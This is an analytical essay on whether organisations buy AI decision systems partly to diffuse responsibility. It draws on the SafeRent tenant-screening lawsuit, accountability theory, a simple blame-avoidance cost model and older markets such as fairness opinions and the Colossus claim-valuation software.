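# Buyer demand for responsibility diffusion and its effect on AI system design

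## What responsibility diffusion is and why a buyer might pay for it

Responsibility diffusion is the spreading of a decision over people, firms and machines so that no one clearly answers for it. Philosophers and computer scientists have worried about it since at least the 1990s, mostly as an unwelcome side effect of complicated software. A stronger claim is that some organisations want this diffusion and choose AI systems partly to get it. The claim concerns systems that score loan applicants, filter job candidates, remove online posts or nominate military targets. The buyer is the organisation, or the manager within it, that chooses and pays for the system. The vendor is the company or in-house team that builds the system and sets its defaults. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. A buyer has cover if it can reduce blame or liability by pointing to the vendor or the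 software.

### One refusal

In early 2021, Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment managed by Metropolitan Management Group. She had a federal housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the property manager who showed her the apartment saw no reason she would have a problem.

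Metropolitan screened applicants with SafeRent, a product that turns credit history, eviction records and other data into a score between 200 and 800. Louis got 324 and needed 443. The vendor's 11-page report gave her score and, in a box beside it, the recommendation "DECLINE", but didn't explain how SafeRent had weighed the data. In May Metropolitan emailed Louis that its third-party screening service "has denied your tenancy". She sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening" (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*).

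Louis sued both the management company and the software vendor. In its motion to dismiss, the vendor, SafeRent Solutions (2022), told the court that it "does not make housing decisions; housing providers do". The management company said that the software had made the decision, and the one employee whom Louis had met had expected the application to be approved.

The two companies divided control of the decision fairly clearly. The federal judge's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) describes the division, taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as a court must at that stage. A housing provider chooses the minimum score but cannot change the algorithm and does not know how SafeRent calculates the result. SafeRent controls the formula, which ignores the value of a voucher, and does not disclose the weights. Metropolitan could therefore answer for the minimum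 score, for treating it as final and for refusing to hear an appeal, while SafeRent could answer for the formula. The employee could answer only for making an encouraging prediction. Louis had the most relevant evidence, her record of paying rent, but neither company had to consider it.

There is some reason to doubt Metropolitan's "cannot." A different management company that also used SafeRent refused the other named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, but accepted her after she appealed with the help of a housing advocacy group. The product evidently allowed an override, at least as that company used it.

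Kelley dismissed part of the case against SafeRent but allowed housing-discrimination claims to proceed against both companies. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for more than $2.2 million and admitted no fault. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent also agreed not to recommend approving or declining voucher holders unless civil rights experts had validated the model.

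### What it means to answer for a decision

Much of the later writing on algorithms has adopted a definition of accountability from political science. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because a publisher need not take questions from anyone. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being accountable from volunteering information.

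By this standard, Metropolitan was not accountable to Louis. It told her the result, but she could not question it or impose any consequences. It became accountable to a court about a year later because she found lawyers.

People often use "liability" and "accountability" interchangeably. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. SafeRent's settlement is an example of compensating without answering, since the company still maintains that its scores comply with the law. Diffusion can reduce either liability or accountability, and a buyer may care much more about avoiding lawsuits than about avoiding having to explain itself, or the reverse.

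### How responsibility gets lost

Cooper and colleagues were returning to a 1996 essay by one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, in which she named four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The most familiar is "many hands". One team writes a module, another company supplies the next, the system runs on someone else's hardware, and no single person made the choice that caused the harm. Machine learning involves more people still, because developers now build on pre-trained models whose makers did not know how they would eventually be used. The second barrier is "bugs", errors that everyone treats as a natural hazard of programming, so that nobody in particular seems to have made them. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. When a computer takes over a task from a responsible person, people blame the computer as they would have blamed that person, which Nissenbaum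 compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is "ownership without liability", in which the industry asserts strong property rights over its software but disclaims, in click-through licences, the damage that the software does.

Statistical systems give their developers another way to evade responsibility. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses one, the engineers can say that the model is performing within its expected margin of error. If the patient does not accept an average as an explanation of her own case, they can call the miss a bug, and if she rejects that too, they can return to the margin of error. Neither explanation addresses the decision to accept 94% accuracy as good enough.

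None of this requires anyone to want it. Nissenbaum's worry covered honest puzzlement about who was at fault as well as deliberate avoidance.

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Davies (2025) shifts the emphasis from software to organisations. He describes the "accountability sink", a system that hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedure so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. *Accountability sinks*, Working Library's reading note on the book, gives an example that involves no computer. An executive cuts a hotel's cleaning staff, a guest arrives to find the room not ready, and the clerk who hears the complaint can offer a voucher but cannot reach the executive. The sink works by preventing the guest's complaint from affecting how the hotel is run.

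A Working Library also quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, which is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. So anyone who wants to be less accountable can arrange to have less power to change decisions, and "cannot override the outcome" describes such an arrangement.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person instead of disappearing into a sink. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that crushes to protect the driver. In the cases it describes, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technological system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from an auxiliary tank, got it wrong, and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Newspapers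 reported human error, and one Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

When a company buys decision software, the crumple zone (the person who takes the blame when the system fails) is likely to be an employee, perhaps a clerk who approves the system's outputs without the time or the power to change them. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions attribute decisions to the software or to people as it suits them. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost. Workday, a hiring software vendor now in litigation, says that the employer decides.

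### From side effect to demand

A sink or a crumple zone can come about by accident, but *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability* (Vesa and Tienari, 2020) describes an ideology, a "populism of elites", under which organisations exert power and control through algorithms. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as a claim that organisations exploit missing accountability as a strategic resource and defend it by presenting AI as objective and free of human influence. A landlord who says "the score was too low" appears to be reporting a fact, which is harder to argue with than "I did not trust her references". But Vesa and Tienari's paper is an essay in critical management studies, and it does not measure how many organisations behave this way or what they would give up to do so.

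Nguyen and colleagues make a different case. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derive 20 conditions that they argue make accountability impossible within an existing arrangement, however hard anyone tries, because nobody in it is able to answer for what happens. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the incident they examined, the agent operated under a constructed human identity and nobody could identify the person running it. If they are right, responsibility can be diffused even when no buyer wants it to be. But their argument fits an anonymous agent much better than a corporate purchase. Louis had two companies to sue, and the judge had little trouble finding things each might have to answer for. Montgomery concludes more generally that because software cannot bear responsibility, responsibility stays with the people and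 institutions that designed, configured and bought the software.

### Four claims, not one

The thesis that buyers' demand for cover shapes AI systems is a chain:

1. Delegating a decision to a machine lowers the blame that falls on the people and organisations behind it.
2. Buyers expect this and value it.
3. Vendors design their systems to supply it.
4. Decisions about people come out differently as a result.

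Each claim can be true while the next is false. A machine may reduce blame even if no buyer cared about that, just as a firm that moves its call centre abroad for lower wages may also hear fewer complaints at head office. Buyers may want protection from blame without vendors designing for it, because any score from an outside source already protects them enough.

Vendors also want to protect themselves, and in this respect the Louis case fits the thesis poorly. SafeRent argued in its defence that housing providers set the threshold and make the decision, which put the blame back on its own customers. A vendor that mainly sold protection from blame would have had reason to avoid that arrangement.

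A system that hides who decided may still refuse the same applicants, only with a poorer record of who refused them. Likewise, a rise in refusals after a landlord buys a scoring system doesn't show that the landlord wanted to diffuse responsibility, because the landlord may only have wanted a stricter test.

Although the Louis case fits neatly, it is weak evidence for most of the chain. The claim about motive comes from Todd Kaplan, one of her lawyers, who told The Guardian that landlords often use such systems to "avoid engaging" with applicants and to pass the blame to a computer. He may be right, but a lawyer for one side cannot establish why Metropolitan bought the product. Louis did find another apartment, for $200 more, whose management did not score her by algorithm. This suggests that the algorithm affected the first decision, but she had a low credit score and some card debt, and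 a human reading the same file might also have turned her down.

### The ordinary reasons for buying

Most organisations that buy a decision system can give reasons unrelated to blame. Software is faster than staff and costs less. It may predict better than a tired employee, and it applies the same criteria to every file. SafeRent advertised convenience and accuracy to landlords, offering "self-service" screening that would help them "identify top quality applicants".

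Such promises can be false. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) criticizes sellers for sometimes presenting these systems as a cure for human fallibility, when a system that learns from biased decisions will repeat them. But a buyer who believes a false promise in good faith is still paying for accuracy.

Buyers who want savings or accuracy should sometimes behave differently from buyers who want cover. A buyer who wants savings should lose interest if staff still have to read every file. A buyer who wants accuracy should ask for error rates, compare the scores with what tenants later did, and welcome a reference that documents 16 years of rent payments. A buyer who wants cover can do without the savings and the evidence of accuracy, and may prefer not to know how accurate the scores are. Other behaviour fits several motives. A ban on appeals, for example,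 saves time and money and also avoids arguments.

Consistency is the hardest motive to distinguish from a desire for cover. A manager who grants exceptions may be accused of favouritism, and a landlord subject to anti-discrimination law has a legitimate reason to apply one cut-off to everybody. Metropolitan's refusal to hear appeals fits that reason as well as it fits an accountability sink. The buyer's record-keeping is a better clue. A firm that expects to defend its consistency needs records from which an outsider could later reconstruct each decision's inputs, settings and reasons, and identify the person responsible. If the firm wants cover instead, it is better off with sparse records, or with records that trace responsibility only as far as the vendor.

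Buyers can also have mixed motives, and one who mainly wants speed may still welcome protection from blame. The useful test is therefore whether a buyer comparing two systems that match on cost, speed, accuracy and consistency would choose, or pay more for, the one that makes it harder to say who decided.

### The firm and the manager

The answer may depend on whether the buyer is the company or a manager inside it. Bovens distinguishes corporate accountability, in which a forum holds the organisation to account without working out who inside it did what, from individual accountability, in which each official answers for his or her own contribution. Pointing to software may achieve little in a court that takes the corporate approach. Louis sued Metropolitan as a company, and her claims survived the motion to dismiss despite what the email had said about a third-party service. The suit named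 two companies but not whoever at Metropolitan had chosen the cut-off of 443. A manager inside the firm answers to superiors instead, and they may accept "the vendor's score was below our cut-off" as a good explanation.

A manager's interests can conflict with the firm's. The manager may spend the firm's money on a system that protects the manager but leaves the firm to face any lawsuit. The firm may prefer a system in which a named employee approves every output, so that the employee can be blamed when one goes wrong. Evidence that managers want protection from blame therefore does not show that their employers would knowingly pay for it.

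## Economic theory: when a buyer prefers a system that hides who decided

Hiding who decided has drawbacks for the buyer, even when the vendor charges nothing extra for it. If nobody can reconstruct a decision, the buyer's own staff lose a way to find and correct mistakes. The buyer also finds it harder to take credit for decisions that turn out well. Political scientists studied a similar tradeoff in the 1980s, when they tried to explain why elected politicians give away power they worked hard to win.

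### Legislators who give power away

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats and push unpopular decisions onto others. They may also give up discretion, even when it gives them a good chance to claim credit.

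*Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power* (Fiorina, 1986) treated delegation as a choice legislators make under uncertainty. A legislature can leave the courts to interpret and enforce a statute, or it can give that job to an agency. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson, 2006) calls this perhaps the most basic decision a legislature makes when it delegates. An agency that writes the rules takes some of the blame and some of the credit for them. A legislator who thinks only of reputation should therefore prefer the agency if it would take more blame than credit, and the courts if it would take more credit. Negativity bias makes the agency more attractive. If voters punish a bad result twice as hard as they reward a good one, and good and bad results are equally common, a legislator who gives up half the credit and half the blame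 loses less reputation overall than one who keeps all of both.

The argument remains popular with critics of delegation. Schoenbrod (2025), in *Restoring Representative Government*, applies it to trade, where members of Congress can shift blame to the president for the higher cost of imports. Schoenbrod wants the Supreme Court to restrict delegation, so he has reason to stress the least flattering motive for it. Legislators also delegate because agencies have more time and expertise, and a landlord would give roughly the same reason for using a screening company.

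Some evidence suggests that the same asymmetry affects managers. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports a study in which Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials performance data about public bodies. The data made the officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when it showed poor performance. A manager whose superiors react this way has little to gain from good record-keeping and may be blamed because of it.

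Unlike the head of an agency, who can hold a press conference and blame the legislature, a scoring model cannot respond to blame. Its vendor can, however, as SafeRent did in court.

### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

In a standard economic model, advice affects a decision by changing what the decision maker believes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds another effect by assuming that a person who goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra personal penalty.

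The running example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have committed no crime and appeared in court causes a loss, *a*. Releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear causes a loss, *b*. The judge should release whenever the chance of a crime or failure to appear is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the algorithm recommends jail, a judge who releases the defendant and turns out to be wrong bears *b* plus a penalty, *d*, so the cut-off falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*).

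If, for illustration, *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Adding a penalty of 4 for defying a jail recommendation lowers the cut-off to 12.5%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20%, after weighing the recommendation with everything else, will then jail someone they would have released without the penalty.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions on average. Decisions get worse because the judge makes less use of what they learned from watching the defendant answer questions in court, which the algorithm has not seen. If the penalty is large and the algorithm knows much less than the judge, even the best recommendations can produce worse results than none.

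Decision-makers may expect a larger penalty for a bad outcome if they went against accepted practice or a recommendation. A doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient may have to defend that choice in a malpractice suit. A hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily when every indicator was favourable than when the hire went against a pre-employment test's recommendation. The manager is less likely to be penalised for rejecting a good applicant, since nobody sees how well that applicant would have done the job.

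Fear of blame isn't the only possible reason people follow a recommendation closely. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. If people measure gains and losses from the recommendation, a mistake made by departing from it hurts more, even if no superior ever learns of it. So if court records like those in Alex Albright's study of bail decisions showed judges following a tool closely, that alone would not show that the judges feared blame.

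The model also doesn't explain why anyone would buy a system to protect themselves from blame. In its basic form, a judge who follows the recommendation and errs faces the same penalty as a judge who errs without one. The tool only adds a penalty for departing from the recommendation, so a judge might welcome its information but would have no reason to welcome the penalty. To explain demand for protection from blame, the model would have to assume that following the tool reduces blame below what the decision maker would have faced alone. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest something close to this when they remark that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk if the algorithm agrees, but they don't include it in their equations.

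### A simple model of the purchase

That assumption is easy to write down. For each decision, the buyer's expected blame is the chance of harm, times the loss if the buyer takes the full blame, times the share of blame that sticks:

expected blame = *p* × *L* × *s*

In an invented example, a buyer is choosing between two systems that cost the same and are equally accurate when installed. Each decision has a 2% chance of causing harm, and full blame would cost the buyer $50,000, so the expected cost of full blame is $1,000 per decision. The buyer would bear 90% of that cost with a traceable system and 50% with an opaque one. The traceable system also has records that help staff correct errors, which is worth $150 per decision.

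| Per decision (invented figures) | Traceable system | Opaque system | Opaque system, if a missing record makes all the blame stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame at stake | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share that sticks | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Expected blame | $900 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Value of corrected errors | $150 | $0 | $0 |
| Net cost to the buyer | $750 | $500 | $1,000 |

The opaque system is worth $250 more to the buyer than the traceable one. If a court, regulator or employer treats a missing record as proof of fault, the traceable system is worth $250 more instead, even though neither system's accuracy has changed.

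More generally, the buyer prefers the opaque system whenever the blame it avoids is worth more than the corrections it gives up. With these figures, that holds as long as the user of the opaque system bears less than 75% of the blame. A rule about missing records would therefore reverse the buyer's preference only if it applied in more than 50% of the cases that caused harm. If it applied in only 40%, the user's expected share of the blame would be 70%, and the buyer would still be $50 better off with the opaque system.

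When harm is rare, a buyer may still prefer the opaque system, depending on how much the traceable system's records are worth. If the chance of harm falls to 0.5% and the records are still worth $150, the buyer prefers the traceable system, because the opaque one now saves only $100 of blame. But rarer harm probably means fewer errors to correct. If the records' value falls in proportion, to $37.50, the buyer prefers the opaque system again.

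The result depends mostly on the shares of 90% and 50%, which are invented. If people blame the buyer equally whichever system it uses, the demand for hiding who decided disappears, and the buyer always does better with the system that keeps records. The model also counts only harm that someone might blame on the buyer. A good tenant who is refused and applies elsewhere without complaining has lost something, but the landlord's expected blame is zero, and a traceable system would bring the landlord no benefit from her case unless somebody looked into it.

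### When the firm pays and the manager chooses

The analysis so far assumes that the buyer is a single person. When a manager chooses on a firm's behalf, the manager may still want a system that hides who decided, even if the law makes the firm fully liable, because the manager's interests conflict with the firm's.

If the firm must pay for all harm whether or not anyone kept records, then under the same invented figures its expected damages are $1,000 per decision with either system. The firm therefore prefers the traceable system, because it gets the $150 of corrections. The manager pays no damages and gets none of the $150, but risks a lost promotion or a dismissal, valued here at $10,000 if superiors lay the full blame on the manager. With a 2% chance of harm, expected career blame is $180 with the traceable system and $100 with the opaque one. The manager therefore gains $80 by choosing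 the opaque system, while the firm loses $150.

Doubling the damages does not change this comparison, since the firm pays them either way. Higher damages help only if the firm responds by changing the manager's incentives. Superiors could, for instance, hold the manager fully to blame whenever a record is missing. Expected career blame under the opaque system would then be $200, and the manager would prefer the traceable one by $20. This requires superiors to notice how a system keeps records before something goes wrong.

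The split is plausible but is supported mostly by reasoning. McLaughlin and Spiess use the hiring manager as a motivating example and do not measure any harm to careers. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) describe officeholders' losses from blame in terms of their public career goals, which fits a government purchaser better than a property company. If the split matters, demand for protection from blame should be weaker where the person choosing the system also owns the business, such as a landlord with one building, who both pays the damages and suffers from a bad reputation.

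### Design choices that could supply cover

A buyer who wanted a low *s* would rarely have to ask for it explicitly, because several ordinary product decisions could lower it. Each of those decisions also has an innocent explanation. The table presents reasoning about incentives, not evidence that any vendor made these choices to shield buyers from blame.

| Design choice | How it could reduce the buyer's blame | An innocent reason for it |
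|---|---|---|
| Opaque score | The buyer cannot explain a refusal that it does not understand | A complicated model may predict better than a simple one |
| Recommendation in place of a prediction | The buyer followed advice and did not have to judge a risk | Busy staff may misread a probability |
| Threshold set by the vendor | The buyer did not choose the cut-off | The vendor can test a cut-off on data from many customers |
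| Vague goal settings, such as "strict" or "balanced" | Nobody has to state how many wrongful refusals are acceptable | Few customers can put a number on that trade-off |
| Nominal human review | An employee approved the result and can take the blame | A quick look catches gross errors cheaply |
| Short log retention | The evidence may be gone before a complaint arrives | Old personal data costs money to store and can leak |
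| Secrecy clause | The buyer has promised not to disclose how the system works | Disclosure could help competitors, or applicants who want to game the score |

A firm's innocent reasons for deleting records can sometimes be tested. Privacy is a good reason to delete an applicant's bank statements, but a log of who changed the approval cut-off, and when, contains almost no personal data about applicants. If a firm deletes both on the same day, applicants' privacy does not explain why it deleted the log.

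McLaughlin and Spiess argue that if a judge already receives the full risk score, an explicit recommendation based on that score adds no information and can only distort the decision. This assumes that the judge understands the score, and many people find probabilities difficult. Removing the recommendation also may not help much, because a doctor, for example, may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test.

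As a remedy, they suggest an algorithm that sometimes returns "don't know" or withholds its middling scores. In their model, this can improve decisions because it leaves people free to use their own knowledge when the algorithm's predictions are least certain. A buyer who wants accuracy should find this attractive, but one who wants protection from blame should dislike it, because it removes the recommendation in the cases that are hardest to defend.

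Even when everyone is honest, it is not obvious who should set the threshold. The best threshold for a recommendation generally differs from the best threshold for a machine that decides alone, because a person combines the recommendation with other knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess find that if people follow "jail" recommendations too readily, the designer should usually recommend jail less often. A vendor might therefore have a sound reason to keep control of the threshold. But it would need to know how its customers' staff respond to recommendations, which it can learn only from records of what they did.

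Human review, which looks like the simplest way to make someone responsible, can fail to do so for purely logical reasons. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if no agent could have done so, and diffusion, in their narrower sense, if more than one could.

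They give the example of clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. The board decides first. The governor cannot overrule a refusal, but can still refuse clemency if the board agrees to it. Neither can guarantee that the prisoner will be spared, so by this definition neither is responsible if the board refuses and an innocent prisoner is executed.

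A lender that makes a loan only when both the score and an employee approve has the same structure. When it wrongly refuses someone, there is a responsibility gap, because neither the employee nor whoever controls the score could have guaranteed the loan. When it makes a loan it should have refused, either could have stopped it, and each can blame the other. The lender could instead let the employee approve or refuse loans regardless of the score, which would make her the one responsible person. But she would meet the definition whether she had an hour for each file or ten seconds. With ten seconds, she would be a reviewer in name only but would bear full formal responsibility, much like the operators Elish describes as moral crumple zones.

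Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking an arrangement for gaps or diffusion becomes computationally intractable in general as the number of parties grows, though a small table is enough for two parties. A buyer that combines several data suppliers, a vendor and layers of reviewers may create a gap by accident and have no easy way to find it.

### The case for letting responsibility go

Some blame does harm, and a system that reduces it may lead to better decisions. The judge in the earlier example ought to release anyone whose risk is 25% or less, because a release that goes wrong is three times as bad as a needless jailing. If the judge fears the headlines and treats it as nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, and many harmless people stay in jail. If a recommendation to release then makes a bad release seem only a third as bad to the judge as before, the cut-off returns to 25%.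 Similarly, McLaughlin and Spiess note that when the decision maker's priorities already differ from the designer's, the pull of a recommendation may improve decisions even though it suppresses some of what the decision maker knows.

The benefit depends on which recommendation protects the decision-maker from blame. For a landlord, lender or employer, refusal is usually the cautious choice, and its mistakes are already hard to see. Protection for following "approve" could correct excessive caution, while protection for following "decline" makes refusing even easier. But protection for "approve" can also go too far. If it led the judge to fear a bad release only as much as a needless detention, rather than nine times as much, the judge would release people with up to a 50% chance of causing trouble.

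Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes a more ambitious argument that does not depend on anyone being overcautious. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations that no decision can fully resolve. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients wrongs somebody whatever she does, and regret is appropriate even if she chose well. People cope by persuading themselves that nothing tragic happened, by delegating the choice, or by deciding and living with it. Each approach has drawbacks. Delegating to other people can just move the distress to them, as happens when Facebook employs content moderators to look at material that the rest of us would rather not see. Machines do not feel this distress, so Danaher concludes that we should sometimes hand tragic choices to them and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

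An obvious objection is that whoever chose to delegate is still responsible. Danaher considers a version from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who imagines hospital managers letting a machine allocate resources. The managers would be responsible if they allocated the resources themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is terrible, much as two farmers can reasonably send a land dispute to an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. He adds that if the choice was tragic, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the outcome.

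Defenders of algorithms often say that software forces its owners to state their trade-offs, for example between different definitions of fairness. Danaher agrees that it can, but points out that designers can also build a system that weighs many considerations without revealing how. He thinks this opacity may be an advantage for tragic choices, because an explicit trade-off brings back the burden that delegation was supposed to lift. Buyers therefore have at least one principled reason to want an opaque system, and a hospital that bought one for that reason would not necessarily be behaving badly.

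Danaher's argument is a much weaker defence of most commercial purchases. A choice is not tragic merely because it is difficult or the facts are uncertain. Whether Mary Louis would pay her rent was a factual question that her payment history could help answer. Danaher does think that many decisions about scarce public resources are tragic. Some housing decisions might be too, for example if two families in equal need wanted the last flat. As a review of his paper in Jotwell observes, he is also concerned more with moral than with legal responsibility, so his argument gives a buyer little help with a damages claim.

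Danaher recognises that a company could call a choice tragic to escape blame, so he proposes safeguards. Before delegating the choice, the people in charge should ask openly whether it is tragic and whether the machine is reliable enough to make it. If serious and unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without finding anyone liable. These conditions permit a gap in responsibility for the outcome, but they require a clear record of who decided to use the machine and why, so a buyer who wanted to avoid blame for the purchase itself could not meet them.

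## Earlier markets in which buyers paid for cover

Few researchers have measured what an organisation choosing between AI systems would pay for protection from blame, but economists have spent decades studying older services that critics suspect clients buy for that protection. Company boards pay banks to confirm that a merger price is fair, and pension funds pay consultants to recommend fund managers. Both services add to the client's costs and replace hardly any staff, so saving money cannot easily explain the purchase. Insurers have also licensed software that puts a price on pain and suffering. This software is closer to modern AI, but its vendors also promised large savings, which could explain why insurers bought it.

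### Bankers' opinions on merger prices

In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a Delaware company, agreed to sell it after a meeting of about two hours. They relied mainly on a short oral presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and saw no study of what the company was worth. Shareholders sued. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors could be personally liable, even though the price was well above what the shares had been trading for, because they had not informed themselves adequately.

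Boards responded by buying fairness opinions, in which an investment bank or other adviser states whether a price is fair from a financial point of view, usually by checking that it falls within a range. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the law almost never requires these opinions, but that the judgment made them customary by opening a "safe harbor". *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) calls them "effectively mandatory" for the directors of a company receiving a takeover offer.

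Sellers of fairness opinions are open about the legal protection they offer. Mercer Capital's *Second Fairness Opinions* applies the same phrase, "safe harbor", to the decision process that an opinion contributes to. Marshall & Stevens' *Strategic Importance of Fairness Opinions* (2025) advertises a lower risk of shareholder lawsuits alongside help with negotiations. Delaware reduced the original threat to directors in 1986, when it let companies exempt them from paying damages for carelessness, yet boards kept buying the opinions.

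In *Are fairness opinions fair?*, Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009) report that 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers obtained a fairness opinion between 1994 and 2003. They found that the targets' opinions had no effect on how deals turned out. Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium, but their share returns when the deal was announced were 2.3% lower than those of acquirers without one.

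The result for targets is consistent with boards buying protection, but also with honest review, because a bank that examines a fair price and approves it will not change the deal. The acquirers' poor returns are also ambiguous, because boards may seek an opinion when they already have doubts about a deal. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for this selection in deals from 1996 to 2011 and found that the opinions did not harm shareholders.

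*The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, also provides direct evidence that some opinions contain information. It compared banks' valuations with offer prices. Banks advising acquirers valued the target well above the offer on average, which makes almost any price look reasonable. Banks advising targets were accurate on average, and their valuations gave investors new information. Directors can therefore buy an opinion mainly for protection and still publish useful information, so evidence that a service is informative doesn't show why anyone paid for it.

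### Consultants who recommend fund managers

A company can put its pension plan's money in an index fund, which tracks the market cheaply, but many companies hire outside managers to try to beat the market. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, found that pension funds' equity managers trailed the S&P 500 by about 1.3 percentage points a year before fees during the 1980s. They explained the continued hiring partly by the interests of the corporate treasurer's staff. If an outside manager does badly, the staff can explain what went wrong and replace the manager. If they had picked the shares themselves, they would have to answer for the loss, and if they had bought an index fund, their superiors might wonder what the office was for. The pension plan therefore pays fees for the staff's protection, which is the conflict between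 firm and manager described earlier.

Many plans also pay a consultant to tell them which managers to hire. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, working paper 2014, published 2016) studied consultants with 90% of the worldwide market, which advised on $25 trillion. The consultants relied more on "soft" factors than on a fund's past performance, and their recommendations had a large effect on where clients put their money. LeCompte's *Investment Consultant Expertise?* summarises an earlier draft, which covered 29 consultants and US share funds from 1999 to 2011. Weighting funds equally, it found that recommended funds earned about 1% a year less than similar funds without a recommendation. The CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a digest of the published paper, reports only that there was no evidence that the recommendations add value.

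Clients might simply have believed the advertising. Consultants claimed that their recommendations added a great deal of value. In *Investment Consultants' Claims about Their Own Performance*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) traced those claims to practices such as including simulated returns and omitting some products without explanation. A pension trustee who believed such figures was trying to buy performance. Cookson and colleagues also found that recommended products stayed closer to their benchmarks than other products did and earned similar returns. That would suit a trustee who fears having to explain an unusual loss, but it would equally suit a cautious trustee who is not worried about blame.

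Outside managers look better in more recent data. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2019), in *Asset managers*, examined institutional accounts with $18 trillion of assets and found that, from 2000 to 2012, the accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.44 percentage points a year after fees. Institutions would not have earned a better return for the risk by combining the index funds and institutional mutual funds available at the time. This weakens the argument that only a desire for cover could explain hiring outside managers. It does not contradict the finding about consultants, because managers can be good on average even if consultants cannot tell which ones are best.

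### Software that puts a price on pain

Colossus, the best-known program for valuing injury claims, began at an Australian insurer in the 1980s. *Insider Tells How Some Insurance Companies Rig The System* (Bartelme, 2012) reports that the insurer's claim costs were rising by 14% a year and that its payments for similar claims varied by more than 80%. Programmers copied the reasoning of the insurer's best adjusters, the employees who assess and settle claims. Within a few years, payments had become more consistent and costs had stopped rising. *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages* (Bonnett, 2005) reports that by 2002, twelve of the top twenty North American insurers used the program.

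The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes how the version at Allstate, a large US insurer, worked:

1. The adjuster picks from about 600 injury profiles and enters the treatment and prognosis.
2. About 10,000 rules convert these entries into "trauma severity points".
3. A curve converts the points into a range of dollar amounts for general damages, which are mainly compensation for pain and suffering.
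4. The program adds medical bills and lost wages, and subtracts for any share of the fault that the adjuster assigns to the injured person.

Each insurer sets the value of a point by "tuning" the curve, in principle to match recent settlements. The medical rules do not determine that value.

Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, explain how an insurer could tune Colossus to recommend lower settlements. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top expert on Colossus before he joined the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. If claims of a certain kind have been settling for $10,000, the insurer can lower the curve until the top of the recommended range is $8,000, a cut of 20%. It can also leave high settlements and jury verdicts out of the sample used for tuning, or train adjusters to enter a herniated disc as a soft-tissue injury. These two indirect methods are harder for an outsider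 to detect because the insurer hasn't visibly lowered the curve.

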